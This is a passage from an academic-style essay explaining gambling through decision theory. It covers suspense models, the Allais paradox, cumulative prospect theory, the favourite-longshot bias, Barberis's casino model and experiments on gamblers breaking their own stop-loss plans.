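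Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, proposed such a theory. They start from a person's beliefs about how something will end, such as her chance of leaving the casino ahead. A moment is suspenseful if that belief is about to change a lot, and surprising if it has just changed a lot. In their baseline version,

suspense = √(expected sum of squared changes in belief at the next step)

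where the sum runs over the possible endings. For surprise, the actual change in belief replaces the expected one.

The square root means that people prefer to have their suspense spread out. The expected squared changes add up to the same total however many steps it takes to settle the result. With 100 equal steps, each has a hundredth of the total, so each provides a tenth as much suspense as settling the result in one step would. Together they provide ten times as much.

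This explains why someone might bet $10 at a time, which made no sense for the motorcycle buyer because she would probably lose everything. At 40 spins an hour, those bets would give her more than 47 hours of play on average, and the extra loss, compared with a single $1,000 spin, would be about $20 an hour. Small bets give her a very poor chance of getting the motorcycle, but $20 an hour may be a reasonable price for entertainment. Ely and colleagues say their model explains why people spend time as well as money in casinos.

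They also simulated 20,000 visits by a blackjack player who starts with $100, bets $10 a hand and stops at $200 or nothing. Las Vegas casinos allow doubling down and splitting, which let a player raise the stake partway through a hand. Both options increased suspense and surprise in the simulations.

Some evidence for the theory doesn't rely on anyone's choice to bet. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) reports an experiment that varied the suspense in a task modelled on blackjack, and the theory helped to explain how people felt. Forrest, Tena and colleagues (2019), in *Unscripted drama*, analysed nearly 50,000 minutes of television audience figures for English Premier League football and found that suspense and surprise helped to draw viewers. These results make it believable that people value suspense, but they don't show how much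 a gambler would pay for it, since television viewers have no money at stake. Some people may not like suspense. Ely and colleagues cite rival models of people who prefer to get all their news at once, and such a person would rather have a single spin decide the evening's result.

Corrao, Fudenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization, Surprise, and Adversarial Forecasters*, add suspense directly to expected utility. They measure it by how badly even the best forecaster would do at predicting the result. In their example, a football fan gets a utility of 1 if her team wins and −1 if it loses, plus a constant γ times the variance of the result. If p is the chance of a win, the match is worth

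2p − 1 + 4γp(1 − p)

With γ = 1 this is highest at p = 0.75. She prefers a match that her team may lose to one that it is certain to win, so dominance still fails. But the bonus now gets smaller as the risk does. If γ is large enough to make a coin flip for $10 worth an extra $1, the bonus on the flip between $99.90 and $99.80 is a small fraction of a cent, and she takes the sure $100. The model violates independence, even when all the options are gambles.

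### Stakes, speed and quitting

The effect of enjoyment on bet size depends on how the bonus varies with the stake. If a spin is equally enjoyable at any stake, the player should bet the table minimum, because a larger bet costs more and adds no pleasure. A bonus proportional to the variance favours larger bets. With the value of γ that makes the $10 coin flip worth an extra $1, a player who otherwise cares only about expected money would bet on red only if she could stake more than about $5.28, and she would prefer to stake as much as possible. Neither extreme is realistic. Ely and colleagues suggest that there is little suspense when a person has nothing at stake, and that very high stakes spoil the enjoyment, as when someone is waiting for the result of an operation. It seems most plausible that players will choose moderate stakes, which will differ from person to person.

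The casino takes its share of every bet, so a faster game costs more per hour. Betting $10 on red costs about $21 an hour at 40 spins an hour, and $42 at 80. Someone who values an evening in company at the table should therefore prefer a slow game, while someone who values the suspense of each spin may want a faster one, up to a point. Ely and colleagues note that a tennis match in fast-forward would probably lose much of its appeal, because the viewer needs time to relish the drama.

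The player should stop when the next spin is worth less to her than it costs, perhaps because she is tired or bored. Money she has already lost gives her no reason to continue, and should make her slightly more careful. If the square-root player has lost half of her $100 and a spin is still worth 20 cents to her, the largest bet she will accept falls from about $3.30 to about $3. A taste for play is therefore consistent with taking $40 to the slot machines, enjoying the games and going home when the money is gone. It does not explain why a player would double her stakes to win the $40 back, or ask the casino to bar her from a game she willingly pays to play.

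## Overweighting of small probabilities

The curve in the utility of money and the bonus for enjoyment both change an outcome's value, but not its probability. A third possibility is that people give an outcome more or less weight than its probability, even when they know the probability exactly. Someone who gives a 1% chance of a fortune more than 1% weight has an obvious reason to buy a lottery ticket. This weighting also violates the independence axiom. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that reveals the violation, whatever utility a person assigns to money.

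### The Allais choices

An organiser draws one of 100 numbered tickets at random. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a person chooses first between lotteries A and B, then between C and D.

| Lottery | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| B | $500 million | nothing | $100 million |
| C | $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
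| D | $500 million | nothing | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. Many of them also prefer D to C, because D's prize is five times as large and the chance of winning it is only slightly lower (10% rather than 11%).

Suppose such a person has a utility function U over money, with amounts in millions. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so those tickets cancel out of the comparison. She prefers A to B only if

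0.11 × U(100) > 0.10 × U(500) + 0.01 × U(0)

C and D also pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and cancelling those tickets leaves the same condition for preferring C to D as for preferring A to B. So anyone who maximises expected utility and takes A must also take C. No utility curve is consistent with choosing both A and D. If U(0) is 0 and U(100) is 1, choosing A requires U(500) to be below 1.1, and choosing D requires it to be above 1.1.

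Experts make these choices too. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers two choices with the same structure, with prizes of $25,000 and $75,000 that depended on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index. Of these managers, 53% chose the combination that violates independence. In a version about a football game, 46% of 98 Stanford students chose it, even though one student in ten, picked at random, would receive the outcome of one of their choices.

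### Cumulative prospect theory

In the expected utility formula, Tversky and Kahneman's *cumulative prospect theory* replaces the utility of final wealth with a value function v and the probabilities with decision weights.

The value function applies to gains and losses from a reference point, which is usually what the person has now:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x
v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

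The exponent of 0.88 makes the curve slightly concave for gains and slightly convex for losses, so the second $100 won or lost matters a little less than the first. The coefficient of 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss takes away 2.25 times as much value as a gain of the same size adds.

The weighting function turns a probability p into

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

When δ is 1, w(p) equals p. When δ is below 1, the function overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones. It is steep near 0 and 1 and shallow in between, because people notice a change from impossible to possible, or from likely to certain, more than a change from 30% to 40%. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates of δ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. *A Model of Casino Gambling* (Barberis, 2009) uses the average, 0.65, for both, as do the calculations below.

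To calculate the weights from w, we rank the gains from best to worst. The best gain has weight w(p), where p is its probability. The weight of every other gain is w of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w of the chance of doing better. For losses, we start from the worst. In lottery B, the $500 million has weight w(0.10), or about 0.18. The $100 million has weight w(0.99) − w(0.10), or about 0.75, compared with its probability of 0.89. The remaining 0.07 is the weight on the 1% chance of nothing.

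The ranking preserves stochastic dominance, the principle that caused problems for the utility of gambling. The original 1979 version of prospect theory applied w to each probability separately. Splitting one likely prize into many unlikely, slightly smaller ones could therefore raise a gamble's value, because each small probability was overweighted.

With these weights, the Allais choices are no longer contradictory. If $100 million has a value of 1, the person prefers A when $500 million has a value below about 1.39, and prefers D when it is above about 1.05, so any value in between fits both choices. But the 1992 value curve makes $500 million about 4.1 times as good as $100 million, which is well above that range, so a person with that curve would take B. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the curve from prizes of no more than $400, and it presumably flattens much faster for sums this large.

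The estimates come from 25 graduate students, who each made many choices between gambles and sure sums. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its expected value, but a 95% chance at only $78. To the median student, a 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as losing $8 for certain, and a 95% chance was as bad as losing $84. So the students tended to seek risk when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and to avoid it when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely. This fourfold pattern appeared in 22 of the 25.

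Tversky and Kahneman paid their students a flat fee, so the students' choices did not affect their pay. They respond to this concern by citing an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata, in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at those stakes, the Beijing students on average valued a 5% chance of winning at three times its expected value. Kachelmeier and Shehata asked for selling prices, which tend to be higher than the values inferred from people's choices, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

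### Lottery tickets and even-money bets

Barberis gives the example of a person who prefers a 1 in 1,000 chance of $5,000 to a sure $5. The two have the same expected value. Under the 1992 estimates, with δ at 0.65, the calculation is:

- The weight on winning is w(0.001), or about 0.011 instead of 0.001.
- The value of winning is 5,000^0.88, or about 1,799.
- The value of the ticket is the product of the two, about 19.9.
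- The value of the sure $5 is 5^0.88, or about 4.1.

She takes the ticket, which is worth as much to her as a sure $30. If she didn't weight the probabilities, its value to her would be only 1.8, and she would take the $5.

If she has to buy the ticket, its price becomes a probable loss, which loss aversion magnifies. She would still pay up to about $12 for it, so she would accept a lottery that returned less than half of the money staked. The same weights make her buy insurance, because she values a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5,000 at about −44.7 and a sure loss of $5 at only −9.3. Both results follow at any level of wealth, whereas Friedman and Savage needed a utility curve with bends at particular levels of wealth to get them.

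As Barberis stresses, the person in the example knows that her chance is exactly 1 in 1,000. The 0.011 is the weight she gives that chance in her decision, not her estimate of it. Someone who believed that her chance was 1.1% might give up the ticket on learning the true figure, but telling this buyer the odds should change nothing, because she already knows them.

This number is uncertain. Tversky and Kahneman say that their formula fits well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and that people may either greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them. The result is also sensitive to δ. Using 0.61, their estimate for gains, raises the weight from 0.011 to 0.014 and the ticket's value from 19.9 to 26.

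Even-money bets are much harder to explain with the theory. If the same person considers putting $10 on red, the weights on winning and losing are 0.42 and 0.45, both below the true probabilities, and a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The bet is as bad for her as a certain loss of $2.22, over four times the expected loss of 53 cents, and she would not play unless a win paid about $27. The median student was similarly cautious, and wanted a prize of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

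A $10 bet on a single number, which pays $350, has the same expected loss as $10 on red but is more attractive to the gambler. She narrowly refuses it if δ is 0.65 and narrowly accepts it with the separate estimates of δ for gains and losses. Probability weighting makes people want a small chance of a large gain, which red does not offer. Barberis shows that a player can turn a series of even bets into something like a lottery ticket by planning to stop when she is losing, though she may not want to keep to the plan. He also suspects that enjoyment is at least as important as prospect theory in explaining why people go to casinos.

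### The favourite-longshot bias

Jullien and Salanié (2005), in *Empirical Evidence on the Preferences of Racetrack Bettors*, mention the common claim that betting at a racetrack involves a kind of utility that laboratory experiments can hardly reproduce. Races also provide an enormous record of real bets, which shows that people bet too much on horses that are unlikely to win (longshots) and too little on favourites, given how often each kind wins.

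*Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) measured the bias in all 6.4 million starts by horses in American races between 1992 and 2001. Always backing the favourite would have lost 5.5% of the money staked, betting at random 23%, and betting on horses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer about 61%. The paper found the same pattern in Australia and Britain. Researchers have reported it since 1949, with a few exceptions in Hong Kong and Japan.

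Overweighting of small probabilities would produce the bias toward longshots, but so would a convex utility curve. A horse at 100 to 1 whose backers lose 61% of their stakes on average wins about one race in 259. If bettors weight probabilities correctly, they will bet $1 on it only if winning $100 has at least 259 times as much utility as keeping the dollar, where losing the dollar has zero utility. If their utility is instead proportional to money, they will bet only if they treat a 1 in 259 chance as at least 1 in 101. We can repeat this for horses at any odds and build either a utility curve or a weighting function that fits all bets on a horse to win. Without further assumptions about the shapes of the curve and the function, we cannot tell from those bets which explanation is right.

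Snowberg and Wolfers used more complicated bets to compare two explanations of bettors' choices. An *exacta* pays only if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order. Bets on a single horse to win have an average return of about −18% at all odds between 4 to 1 and 9 to 1. If bettors misjudge or misweight chances, an exacta on a 4 to 1 horse followed by a 9 to 1 horse should return about as much as the same two horses in reverse. If they love risk, they should accept a lower return on the riskier order, with the 9 to 1 horse winning. The actual prices fitted misjudged or misweighted chances better than love of risk.

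This is good evidence that the curvature of the utility of money is not the main cause, but much weaker evidence that bettors are making an error. Snowberg and Wolfers call the better-supported explanation "misperceptions", but they acknowledge in a footnote that the same function can also describe a preference among gambles. A bettor who thinks the horse has a 1 in 101 chance would place the same bet as one who knows the chance is 1 in 259 but gives it extra weight. To tell them apart, we would have to ask what they believe or see what they do after learning the true chance.

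Other studies of this question have reached mixed results. Jullien and Salanié (2000), in *Estimating preferences under risk*, used 34,443 British races and found that models which weight probabilities but have no reference point did not fit noticeably better than expected utility. Snowberg and Wolfers nevertheless count this finding in favour of perceptions, and cite a 2007 study by Amit Gandhi that favoured preferences. Charpin found that both cumulative prospect theory and the models without a reference point did better than expected utility on French bets from 2013 to 2015. The results may differ partly because many of these models treat all bettors as alike, when a few enthusiasts could account for much of the money on longshots. Chiappori, Salanié and colleagues (2019), in *From Aggregate Betting Data to Individual Risk Preferences*, showed that under certain conditions one can work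 out how attitudes to risk vary among bettors from the odds alone.

The races also suggest a smaller distortion than the laboratory does. Snowberg and Wolfers fitted a weighting function that Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function*, had proposed:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a)

Their estimate of 0.928 for a gives a 1 in 1,000 chance a weight of about 0.0025. With money valued at face value, a free ticket with that chance of $5,000 would be worth about $12 to a bettor. That is less than the $30 under the 1992 estimates, but still more than twice the ticket's expected value.

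### Whether weighting is an error

Savage thought the Allais preferences were a mistake, and there is a simple argument for his view. On tickets 12 to 100, A and B give the same prize, and so do C and D. The person need only consider what she wants on tickets 1 to 11, where the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. Tversky and Kahneman don't defend the preferences either. They offer their theory as a description of how people choose, and remark that human choices are orderly but not always rational.

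One defence redescribes the outcomes. Someone who draws ticket 11 after choosing B gets nothing when she could have had $100 million for certain, and may feel much worse than someone who chose D and never expected to win. If "nothing, with bitter disappointment" is a separate outcome, preferring A and D is consistent with expected utility and doesn't refute claim C. Under Broome's rule, this redescription is legitimate if the disappointment justifies the preference, which seems plausible for $100 million. The defence is less convincing for someone who expects no disappointment and still prefers A and D.

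The philosopher Lara Buchak defends that person directly. Her *risk-weighted expected utility* (2013) adds a function r, which represents how much a person cares about the better and worse results of a gamble. We start with the utility of the worst outcome, then add each possible improvement, multiplied by r of the chance of getting at least that much. For lottery B this gives

U(0) + r(0.99) × [U(100) − U(0)] + r(0.10) × [U(500) − U(100)]

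If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person gives less weight to unlikely improvements, so the worst outcome matters more to her. If r(p) = √p, the best outcome matters more, and a player whose utility is linear in money would value a $10 bet on red at about +$3.77 and play. The formula works much like the one for gains in cumulative prospect theory, but Buchak intends it as a theory of rational choice. On her view, probabilities represent what a person believes, utilities represent what she wants, and she may decide how far to trade a better worst case against a better chance of something excellent.

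Critics reply that such a person will defeat her own plans. Suppose a woman with r(p) = p² assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 1 to $100 million and 2 to $500 million. A is worth 1 to her and B about 0.990, so she prefers A. She also prefers D to C, at 0.020 against 0.012, which gives her the Allais preferences. Suppose the organiser then draws the ticket and, before she chooses between A and B, tells her whether its number is above 11. If it is, she gets $100 million either way. If it isn't, she can have $100 million for certain or a 10 in 11 chance of $500 million. The gamble is now worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she takes it. Her choices after the announcement amount to lottery B, although she preferred A beforehand, so by her own ranking she would have done better without the information. Someone who maximises expected utility never has a reason to refuse free information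 of this kind.

Buchak accepts that it can be rational to turn down free evidence, because the evidence may lead a person to take a risk that turns out badly. She also rejects the argument that we can consider the tickets separately. A ticket-by-ticket comparison leaves out how bad the worst case is and how widely the results are spread, which are features of the gamble as a whole. This seems a fair answer when a person makes only one choice, such as buying a single lottery ticket, but it is less satisfying when choices come one after another. The woman could stick to a plan to take the sure $100 million, but then she acts against what she prefers at the time. If she foresees that she won't stick to it, she has to settle for B or pay someone to remove the choice.

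Even if Buchak is right, she vindicates only part of cumulative prospect theory. Barberis reports that people tend to prefer a sure $500 to an even chance of $1,000, but prefer an even chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $500. If we give someone $1,000 before offering her the choice between losses, the final results are the same as in the choice between gains: $500 more than she started with, or an even chance of $1,000 more or nothing. Buchak's formula, applied to final results, gives the same answer both times, whatever r is. It can therefore justify a lottery buyer who knows the odds and gives a small chance extra weight, but not someone whose choice reverses when we describe the same money as a loss.

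## Gamblers who depart from their own plans

The woman with Allais preferences wanted the sure $100 million before the draw and the gamble after it, although her plan had already allowed for the news she received. This is *dynamic inconsistency*, in which a person prefers one plan beforehand and another when it is time to act, with no new information to explain the change. It is a familiar problem in gambling, where people resolve to leave after losing $40 and are still playing after losing $200. Models with probability weighting predict this behaviour, which expected utility with fixed tastes rules out.

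### Why an expected utility maximiser keeps to her plan

Suppose a player can make up to five fair even-money bets of $10, one after another. Before she starts, she considers what to do if she wins the first four and is $40 ahead. Her chance of getting that far is 1 in 16. If she plans to leave at that point, this branch contributes

1/16 × U(+$40)

to the expected utility of her plan. If she plans to make the fifth bet, it contributes

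1/32 × U(+$50) + 1/32 × U(+$30)

Once she has won four times, the 1/16 becomes 1 and each 1/32 becomes 1/2. All the chances have grown by the same factor of 16, so whichever option was better before is still better. This holds at every point she can reach. As long as her tastes stay the same, she has no reason to depart from the best plan or to want anyone to hold her to it.

Her plan can be flexible. If she plans to stay until she is bored, she follows the plan by leaving when she gets bored. She may even plan to chase her losses if her utility curve is convex below the amount she arrived with, deciding before she starts that she will keep playing whenever she is behind. Loss chasing alone therefore does not refute claim C, the claim that people's choices fit expected utility over some description of the outcomes. A player who chases losses after planning not to is a much better counterexample.

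The argument fails under probability weighting because decision weights aren't proportional to probabilities. With the weighting parameter δ at 0.5, a 1 in 16 chance has a weight of 0.168 and a 1 in 32 chance has a weight of 0.131, so halving this small chance reduces its weight by only about a fifth. But halving a certainty reduces the weight from 1 to 0.354. A bet that halves the chance of winning in return for a larger prize can therefore look good when a gambler plans it before entering the casino, but bad when the time comes to place it.

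### Barberis's casino

Barberis built his casino model on this effect. A player may make up to five bets, each with an even chance of winning or losing $10. She uses cumulative prospect theory to evaluate her total win or loss when she leaves, so her reference point throughout is the money she arrived with. The bets are fair to keep the calculations simple, and the results are similar when her chance of winning is only 46%.

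Barberis tried 20 evenly spaced values of each of the three parameters (the curvature of the value function, the strength of the weighting and the degree of loss aversion), which gives 8,000 combinations. The player enters the casino for 1,813 of them. In 1,021 of those, she plans to leave early if she is losing and stay if she is winning. In the other 792, she plans the reverse, but most of these combinations are far from what Tversky and Kahneman found in their experiments. The counts depend on which values Barberis chose to test, so they don't estimate how many people would enter.

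Nobody with loss aversion would take one of these bets on its own, but a series of them can be attractive to a gambler who plans to leave as soon as she is losing. The plan gives her a small chance of a large win and a large chance of a small loss, roughly as a lottery ticket does. At Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, five rounds are too few for her to enter the casino, but Barberis shows that she would enter if it allowed at least 26.

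### The last round

She enters, for example, if her curvature is 0.95, her weighting parameter is 0.5 and her loss aversion is 1.5. Suppose she is $40 ahead with one round to go.

- If she stops, she gets 40^0.95, or about 33.3.
- If she plays, she gets at least the value of $30, which is 25.3, plus a weight of 0.354 on the further 15.8 that $50 would add. That makes about 30.9.

So she stops. If she is $40 behind, the same values are multiplied by −1.5, which makes stopping worth −49.9 and playing −46.3, so she plays. Loss aversion multiplies both values by the same factor, so it doesn't affect a choice in which every possible result is a loss.

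At the door, she would have made the opposite choice in both cases. Leaving with $40 instead of $30 would add 8.0 in value, which comes to 1.3 when weighted by 0.168. Playing on could add 15.8, which comes to 2.1 when weighted by 0.131, so she plans to keep playing if she is $40 ahead. On the losing side, playing on would reduce value by 3.1 and leaving would reduce it by 2.0, so she plans to leave.

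Working through the other rounds in the same way shows that she plans to leave if she loses the first bet or ever falls back to even, and otherwise to play all five rounds. In fact, she always plays at least three rounds, then leaves if she is ahead. If she is behind, she plays to the end, unless she gets back to even with one round left.

| Result of the visit | Chance under her plan | Chance given what she does |
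| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 ahead | 3% | 0% |
| $30 ahead | 9% | 13% |
| $10 ahead | 6% | 38% |
| Even | 31% | 19% |
| $10 behind | 50% | 13% |
| $30 behind | 0% | 16% |
| $50 behind | 0% | 3% |

When she arrives, she values the plan at about +3.0, a single bet at −1.6, and the way she actually plays at −6.3, so she would have stayed at home if she had known she would depart from the plan. She also plays for longer, 3.8 rounds on average instead of 2.2. The extra rounds don't change her expected winnings if the bets are fair, but in a real casino each one has an expected loss. Barberis found the same kind of reversal in all 1,021 cases where the player planned to leave when losing.

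### Naive and sophisticated players

This player is *naive*, meaning she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. Barberis notes two ways to be naive. She may not expect the temptation to keep playing, or she may expect it but wrongly believe she can resist. After many visits to the casino, she may learn to expect the temptation, but it may take her much longer to learn that she can't resist it.

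A *sophisticated* player knows what she will do. If she can't bind herself to a plan, she reasons backwards from the last round and usually decides not to enter the casino. She enters for only 753 of the 8,000 combinations, all of them far from the median estimates. This could partly explain why most Americans don't gamble in casinos.

If a sophisticated player can commit herself, she enters in the same 1,813 cases as the naive player and then carries out her plan. She can commit to stopping when she is losing by bringing a little cash and leaving her bank card at home. An expected utility maximiser with fixed tastes would have no reason to take this precaution, since having the card could never make her worse off. Committing to stay when she is winning is harder, but the casino has an interest in helping her. Barberis suggests that this is why some casinos give winners vouchers for meals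 and rooms.

He also shows how casinos could survive competition from lotteries, which offer long-odds bets more conveniently. In his example, the casinos offer better odds than the lotteries and lose money on customers who keep to their plans, but they recover it from naive customers, who stay longer than they intended.

### Playing until ruin

Ebert and Strack went further in *Until the Bitter End*, proving that under certain conditions a naive player with these preferences never stops gambling, however unfavourable the game. At any point, she can plan to quit if she loses a little more and otherwise continue until she has won a lot. She overweights the small chance of a large gain, so the plan seems better than leaving. If she then loses the small amount, she can make a new plan of the same kind instead of quitting. In a game where she loses money on average, she continues until she is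 bankrupt.

The proof requires three conditions:

- The player must be naive.
- Probability weighting must be strong enough to outweigh loss aversion for at least one small, lopsided bet. The usual estimates satisfy this. With loss aversion at 2.25, for example, the chance of winning can be as high as 7.2%.
- A suitable bet, or a sequence of bets that amounts to one, must be available at every moment. Ebert and Strack guarantee this by letting wealth move continuously, with no closing time.

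Barberis's casino doesn't meet the third condition, because a player with one even-money bet left can't construct a long shot. But Ebert and Strack found that if the casino offers bets on a single number at roulette, a player whose preferences fit Tversky and Kahneman's estimates never chooses to stop, whether or not there is a last round. No such result holds for expected utility. Even a risk-lover with an exponentially growing utility curve will stop playing a game with small enough swings and a large enough average loss.

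Ebert and Strack treat the result as a problem for the theory, since most people eventually leave the casino. But the result depends on details. Henderson, Hobson and Tse showed in 2017 that a naive player may stop if she can let a coin toss decide for her.

Hu, Obłój and Zhou confirmed Barberis's main conclusions for much longer casino visits in *A Casino Gambling Model Under Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2023). Barberis had compared every possible plan, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of rounds grows. An earlier version of the paper, *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* (2021), estimated that comparing every plan for eight rounds would take a desktop computer 300 days. Hu, Obłój and Zhou's method handles 20 rounds in about half an hour.

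They found that a naive player who enters never stops while she is behind, even though the smallest bet is now a fixed amount. Under the usual weighting function, she always prefers to play if she is losing and has one round left. With more rounds left, she could plan to play one more and then leave, so she plays then too. But she stops when she is ahead, so this prediction is less extreme than Ebert and Strack's. A sophisticated player never stops later than a naive one.

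### Traders who move their limits

To test these predictions, we need to know what people planned as well as what they did. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a broker that requires its customers to state their plans. The figures below are from the 2023 working paper version.

The data cover 187,521 people in more than 150 countries, who mostly traded on movements in exchange rates with borrowed money. When opening a position, traders had to set a loss limit and a gain limit, at which the broker would close it automatically. They could later move either limit or close the position by hand. These trades resemble casino bets in that half of the positions lasted less than four hours, and earlier research found that active private traders in this market lose money on average.

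Of the traders, 46% most often planned to accept a smaller loss than the gain they hoped for, and 32% most often planned the reverse. The other 22% mostly used the default, which was equal limits. The prediction about plans was therefore right for the largest group but not for a majority of traders.

Traders' reversal after they opened a position was much clearer. They most commonly responded to losses by moving the loss limit further away, and to gains by closing the position before it reached the gain limit. The median position opened with a gain limit about 4 percentage points larger than its loss limit, taking the borrowed money into account. By the time it closed, the loss limit was about 5.5 points larger. Fewer than 40% of positions lost money, but the losses were much bigger than the gains.

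Traders may have had other reasons to move their limits, such as a belief that a falling currency was about to recover. Such a belief may be wrong, but it isn't a change of preference.

### Experiments with binding limits

Heimer and colleagues therefore ran a series of experiments with 2,621 people, in which everyone knew the odds. In the main one, 295 people recruited online could stake 50 cents on a fair bet that would double or lose it. They were in three groups:

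- The first group could make one bet.
- The second could make up to 26 bets and stop at any time.
- The third could also make up to 26, but had to set a gain limit and a loss limit beforehand. These limits were binding, so the game ended when a player reached one of them.

People were at least 20 percentage points more likely to accept the first bet when more bets could follow it. Overconfidence about their plans does not seem to explain this. In a separate test, the researchers told some people that no plan could change the average result, and about 96% of them started betting, compared with 95% of those who hadn't been told.

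Of the people in the third group who chose to play, 84% set a lower limit for losses than for gains, and 7% did the opposite. The average limits were a loss of $4.20 and a gain of $7.99. By contrast, people in the second group, who had no limits, were more than 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it. Chance alone decided who won that bet, so the result must have caused the difference.

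The plans in the third group would have led to a loss 49% of the time and a gain 40% of the time. In the second group, 36% of players lost money and 48% made money. This matches Barberis's model, in which the player plans on many small losses but ends up with many small gains and some large losses.

The players in the second group were different people, so they might have had different plans from the start. Heimer and colleagues found that the difference between plans and behaviour remained even when they assumed that everyone who stayed out of the second group would have planned to stop early after losses.

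Binding limits also made people more willing to play. The third group was 13 percentage points more likely to enter than the second. Heimer and colleagues infer that some people expected to break their plans and wanted to be prevented from doing so. But another experiment, in which 149 people set limits and then learned whether these were binding, complicates this interpretation. Those with non-binding limits were about as willing to play as those with binding ones, yet 81% of the players who reached a non-binding limit went past it.

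Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment", because people seem to trust a limit that won't stop them. This result also weakens the evidence for sophistication. If a non-binding limit attracts people as much as a binding one, making a plan may encourage them to play whether or not they must keep to it. Either way, a limit that a gambler can override may do harm by drawing in someone who would otherwise have stayed away.

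### Which choices reflect welfare

If a gambler plans to stop after a loss and then carries on, it isn't obvious which choice is the mistake. When planning, the gambler gives too much weight to a small chance of a large win, and when carrying on, too much weight to getting back to even. Neither choice would be rational under a standard theory of rational choice.

Heimer and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a further experiment on 160 people. After the first bet, they asked each player to set limits on her total loss and total gain, counting what she had already won or lost. If she had lost one stake and set her maximum loss at one stake, for example, she stopped at once. Her options were the same as before, but the new wording directed her attention to her overall result.

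With this wording, the loss chasing disappeared. Players named a maximum gain that was 2.4 times their maximum loss if they had just lost and 3.3 times if they had just won, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the change of wording removed the chasing but not the plan, Heimer and colleagues took the plan as the measure of what was good for the player. They then used simulations based on cumulative prospect theory to estimate how much welfare players lost by departing from it. For some parameter values, a naive player's loss was equivalent to twice the stake on a single bet.

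The experiment shows that loss chasing depends on how a person looks at the choice, so it is a less reliable guide to what she wants. The experiment is weaker evidence that the plan is right, because asking for a maximum loss and a maximum gain is much like asking for a plan, and the answers would be expected to resemble plans. Asking how much she would give for a chance to break even might have produced the opposite answers.

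### Open and settled losses

Some experiments have found that people take more risk after a gambling loss, and others that they take less. In 2016 Alex Imas, one of Heimer's co-authors, proposed an explanation called the *realisation effect*. As Heimer and colleagues summarise it, people take more risk after a paper loss, which they might still recover before the account is closed, and less after a realised loss, which they have settled. Imas's own experiments supported both predictions.

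Prospect theory can explain the difference by a change in the reference point. The player who is $40 behind takes the last bet because it might reduce her loss to $30. If she pays the $40 and accepts that it is gone, her wealth and the odds are the same, but she now measures gains and losses from her reduced wealth. The same bet then offers an even chance of winning or losing $10. With the same parameters, the bet is worth −1.6 to her and refusing is worth 0, so she refuses.

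This is a problem for claim C if outcomes are amounts of money, because settling a debt doesn't change how much she will own. A defender could count "going home without having won back the loss" as a separate, worse outcome. That reasonably describes how many gamblers feel, and it explains why someone would chase a loss. However, a player who knew she would feel this way could allow for it in her plan. To explain why she breaks the plan, the defender must add either that she mispredicted her feelings or that her tastes changed during the evening.

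The realisation effect also suggests that settling up after each bet should reduce chasing. It fits less well with one diagnostic criterion for gambling disorder, returning another day to win back losses. A gambler who does this has already paid what he lost but evidently doesn't regard the loss as final.

### Other reasons for breaking a plan

Barberis explicitly leaves disordered gambling out of his model, which is about the great majority of gamblers. His player has to leave at the end of the evening, and nothing in the model would make her borrow money to come back. The experiments don't fill this gap, since participants in the main one could lose at most the $13 that the researchers had given them.

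People can also break plans for reasons other than probability weighting. A common explanation for broken resolutions is that people give extra weight to whatever is immediate, so the next bet seems more attractive when it is seconds away than it did that morning. Heimer and colleagues argue that this can't explain their results by itself. It might make people play longer than they planned, but it wouldn't make them stop too early after winning and too late after losing. They also ruled out probability weighting without a reference point, because such a model doesn't distinguish between being ahead and being behind.

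Their evidence therefore favours cumulative prospect theory as an explanation of these reversals. A man who plays past his limit after four drinks, or because he now thinks that red is due, also breaks his plan, but for a different reason. To tell these cases apart, we would have to ask what he believed and whether he also plays on when he is winning. Heimer and colleagues leave open whether people who reverse their plans in this way also have trouble with self-control elsewhere.

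## Mistaken beliefs about the chance of winning

A player who has just watched five blacks in a row may think that red is due. Suppose she has $100, her utility is the square root of her wealth, and she puts the chance of red at 60%, when it is really 18/38, or about 47%. By her own estimate, the expected utility of a $10 bet on red is

0.6 × √110 + 0.4 × √90 ≈ 10.09

which is more than the 10 she gets from keeping her money. So she bets, even though she is risk-averse and takes no pleasure in the game. Any estimate above about 51.3% would persuade her, so she only has to be wrong by four percentage points.

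Savage's theory of *subjective expected utility* covers her case, because the probabilities in its formula are the person's own. His axioms require these probabilities to be coherent, so hers for red, black and green must add up to 1, but they don't have to be accurate. A losing bet may therefore come from a false belief rather than a taste for risk. Her betting is consistent even with claim B, which assumes a single concave curve for final wealth. Unlike the lottery buyer who gives a known chance extra weight, she would stop betting if she learned the odds and believed them.

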